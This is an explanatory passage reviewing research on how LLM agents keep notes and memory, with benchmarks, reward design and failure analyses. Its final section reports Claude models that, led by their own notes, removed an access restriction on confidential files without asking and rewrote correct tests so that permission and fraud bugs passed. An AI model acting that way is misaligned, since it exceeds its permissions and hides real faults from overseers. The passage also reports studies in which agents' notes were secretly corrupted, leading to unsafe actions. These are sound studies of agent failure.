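The Unified Memory Agent's memory is closer to a computer's. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, gave a four-billion-weight version of Qwen3 a bank of entries, each with a title and content. The model can add, update, delete or fetch an entry by its exact title, and can list the titles. For the four-line program, it could add an entry "x" containing 3 and an entry "y" containing 3, update "x" to 7, and fetch "y". Updating a title that doesn't exist or adding one that already exists returns an error message.

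The model reads the text chunk by chunk. For each chunk, it can make any number of changes to the bank, and then it writes a summary of one to three sentences to carry to the next chunk. It receives the questions only after the last chunk. It answers them by reading the bank, and it can also search the original text.

MemAgent, by contrast, takes notes to answer one question that it is given in advance. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this helps by running MemAgent's loop, untrained, with and without the question while taking notes. The average score across 13 benchmarks was 48% with the question and 30% without it.

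In training, the model builds 16 different banks from each text and answers the same *M* questions from each. The reward for the work on one chunk is

$$R = 0.5\,v + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} o_j$$

where *o* is the score on each question and *v* is the share of commands in that chunk that were valid. The first term rewards well-formed commands whether or not the notes are any use, so this is not quite a reward for the final result alone. The second term is the same for every chunk, and the model gets no signal about which of its entries helped.

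The group trained one version on several kinds of question answering and classification and tested it on the 13 benchmarks. In six of them the model has to learn a way of sorting sentences from labelled examples, and in the rest it has to find facts in long documents or conversations. A language model graded the answers. These are the average scores:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the original text, no notes | 42.2% | 62.6% |
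| Notes and search | 59.7% | 75.9% |

Notes raised the untrained model's score by 17.5 points and the trained model's by 13.3. Training raised the score by 20.4 points even without notes, because the reward also taught the model to search better. Much of what reinforcement learning adds to such an agent is therefore better searching rather than better note-keeping.

### Keeping accounts for 500 days

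Zhang's group also built Ledger-QA, a benchmark whose questions cannot be answered from a single passage. A user mentions purchases in a series of conversations on different dates, and the questions ask for totals, such as the amount spent on meals from January to March. The group trained a second version of the model on texts of 10 conversations and tested it on texts of up to 500.

| Method | 2 conversations | 10 | 50 | 500 |
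|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, as much as fits | 63.1% | 21.4% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Automatic search | 80.6% | 21.4% | 10.5% | 5.8% |
| Notes without training | 58.3% | 29.1% | 32.4% | 9.6% |
| Notes with training | 87.4% | 63.1% | 45.7% | 25.0% |

The limit on text in the top row was 16,000 tokens, about half of it for the conversations, so that row doesn't test a long context. Taking away the trained model's access to the original text barely changed its average score, so much of its performance came from its notes. About a third of its writes to the bank were updates to existing entries, so it had learned to revise its notes as well as add to them.

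However, the numbers in the bottom row fall steeply, and the figure for 500 conversations is uncertain. The trained model got 26 of the 104 questions right when a language model graded its answers, but only 8 when the group graded them by matching their words with the correct answers.

Arithmetic is part of the problem. The model added five random amounts of money correctly only 25.4% of the time before training and 25.1% after. Training didn't improve its adding, which supports the group's view that the gains came from better notes. The low accuracy also means that any total the model worked out was likely to be wrong.

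The group inspected all 57 wrong answers among the 105 questions on 50 conversations. In 37 cases the notes were wrong because the model had written a wrong amount, left something out of a total, or kept an old value that conflicted with a newer one. In the other 20 the notes were good but the model reasoned badly. In one of the bad notes, the model added two purchases from the same day, 145.50 and 25.99, and stored 166.49 instead of 171.49. It then answered every later question that included that day incorrectly, even though it found the right entry.

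The mistakes were different on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about very long conversations. Of the 50 that the group examined, 12 came from missing or incomplete notes, 19 from failing to find a note that was there, and 19 from misusing what the model had found.

### What the model brought, what the prompt asked for, and what the reward added

These agents are all told to take notes, so they did not have to discover that writing things down is useful. MemAgent's code prompts the model for new notes after every chunk. The Unified Memory Agent's prompt explains what kinds of fact to store and tells the model always to store them with its commands. The prompt in *MEM1* (2025), another reward-trained agent, instructs the model to write a "concise, cumulative summary" at every step and calls it the model's persistent memory. The agents mainly have to learn from the reward which facts to keep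 and how to avoid losing them.

A model must also be able to write sensible notes before reinforcement learning begins, because the training can strengthen only what the model sometimes does. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with a four-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5. The model had no special memory commands, only a folder and the ordinary commands programmers use to create, search and edit files. The tasks were shopping over several sessions, repairing software, researching questions and improving machine-learning programs. Whenever the text got too long, the code cleared it, leaving only the files.

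Before training, the model gave the tokens of these file commands an average probability of between about 30% and 93%, depending on the purpose. The dedicated memory commands of another system, AgeMem, had lower probabilities for every purpose, probably because the model had seen many file commands in its earlier training on code. When Luo's team trained the same model with AgeMem's commands, it tried to use them in only 53 of 261,941 responses, and it never completed the sequence of storing something, fetching it and using it.

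When given file commands, the model did learn to keep notes. It had to save one file each time the code cleared its text, but Luo's team counted only what it did beyond that. The share of attempts in which it voluntarily stored, fetched and used something rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a network start using a store on its own initiative, though even by the end it did so in only about one attempt in five.

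Training raised average success from 17.4% to 54.4%. Success reached only 21.1% when the team left the memory commands out of the training signal and changed nothing else, and 41.8% when it trained a model that could keep only the one compulsory file. So both training the file commands and letting the model keep other files mattered.

Two other systems show smaller gains. The agent in *From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* (2026) averaged 62.7 with training and 48.4 without, using the same stored notes and commands for reading them. *Memory-R1* (2025) reports success on LoCoMo after training on only 152 examples, and its agent also handled two other benchmarks of long conversations without further training. So few examples could hardly have taught the model to recognize or summarize facts about a person, so it must have had most of that ability already.

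As *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) points out, a reward for final results doesn't show whether an agent's notes helped, because the agent may have succeeded in spite of them. The researchers therefore ran the agent on each task with and without its notes and rewarded it for the difference. The agent then made fewer unnecessary notes and completed more tasks.

### Blank, swapped and corrupted notes

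Luo's team also altered trained agents' files when the code first cleared the text. Blanking the files lowered average success by 14.1 points, and replacing them with files from a different task lowered it by 11.5. This is good causal evidence that the agents used what they had saved. But either drop would leave success at around 40%, far above the untrained model's 17.4%. Most of what the training added seems to be skill at the tasks, although an agent with blank files can recover some of what it lost by looking at its work again.

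The same kind of test has shown that agents tend to trust their notes. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers secretly altered an agent's notes while it worked on problems it had solved when its notes were left alone. When they altered a plan the agent had just written, it followed the false plan to the end. When they altered a fact and the agent then cleared its conversation, it never recovered, because it had nothing left to check the note against. While it still had the conversation, it could sometimes notice the conflict.

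*StateWise* (2026) made the same comparison in 150 cases. One wrong record was enough to make agents fail at tasks and take unsafe actions. Deleting the record reduced the harm but left the agents without information they needed.

*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its memory every night and loses more recall when errors in its material look plausible than when they are obvious. With clean material, its recall fell 8 points overnight. When the researchers replaced 40% of the material with unrelated text, recall fell 14 points, and in one run the agent wrote 112 notes marking material as corrupted, though nobody had warned it. When they instead altered details in 40% of the material, recall fell 21 points and the agent wrote one such note.

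Repeated summarizing has a similar effect without any sabotage. In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent that kept summarizing its own memory retained 33% to 56% of twelve facts from a long document, and it retained the fewest when it summarized most often. An agent that could fetch the original passages retained about 95%.

For agents that work over several sessions, notes seem to work better than a long context alone. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark in which later sessions depend on earlier ones, replacing an active memory with a long context alone lowered task completion from over 80% to about 45%. The Unified Memory Agent also saves time by reading the text only once. It took 107 seconds to answer ten questions on a text of 528,000 tokens, while MemAgent, which restarts its loop for each question, took over 4,700.

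### Notes in commercial assistants

According to Sung and colleagues, commercial language models already have several layers of memory, with agents that manage the flow of information between them. Developers can also add a store to an existing model without training it. Mem0 keeps an external store for the model, and Letta Code keeps its notes as files. Neither helped the small Qwen model much in Luo's tests, where it succeeded 19.7% of the time with Mem0, 17.8% with Letta Code and 17.4% with plain files. A larger model may well benefit more, since it needs less help deciding what to write.

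*The Memory Trap* (2026) examined notes that Anthropic's Claude models wrote for themselves, and found that the notes could lead the models to apply a lesson too broadly. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a note after deleting a scratch file. In a later task, the note led it to remove, without asking anyone, a step that restricted access to confidential case files. It did this in all 10 runs.

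Another of its notes, from repairing ten outdated software tests, was to correct the test and leave the code alone. The next problem was a real bug in a program that checks permissions. With the note, the agent rewrote a correct test to accept unknown users deleting things, although it had noticed the bug. Without the note, it left the failing test in place and reported the bug. Claude Sonnet 5 behaved much the same on a faulty fraud check. It changed the correct test with each of six notes it had written earlier, but in none of the 12 sessions without notes.

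In these cases the store returned exactly what the model had written. The advice about tests was sound for the ten outdated ones, but the note didn't say that it applied only to outdated tests. An exact memory doesn't help with this kind of mistake, because the model makes it when choosing what to write.
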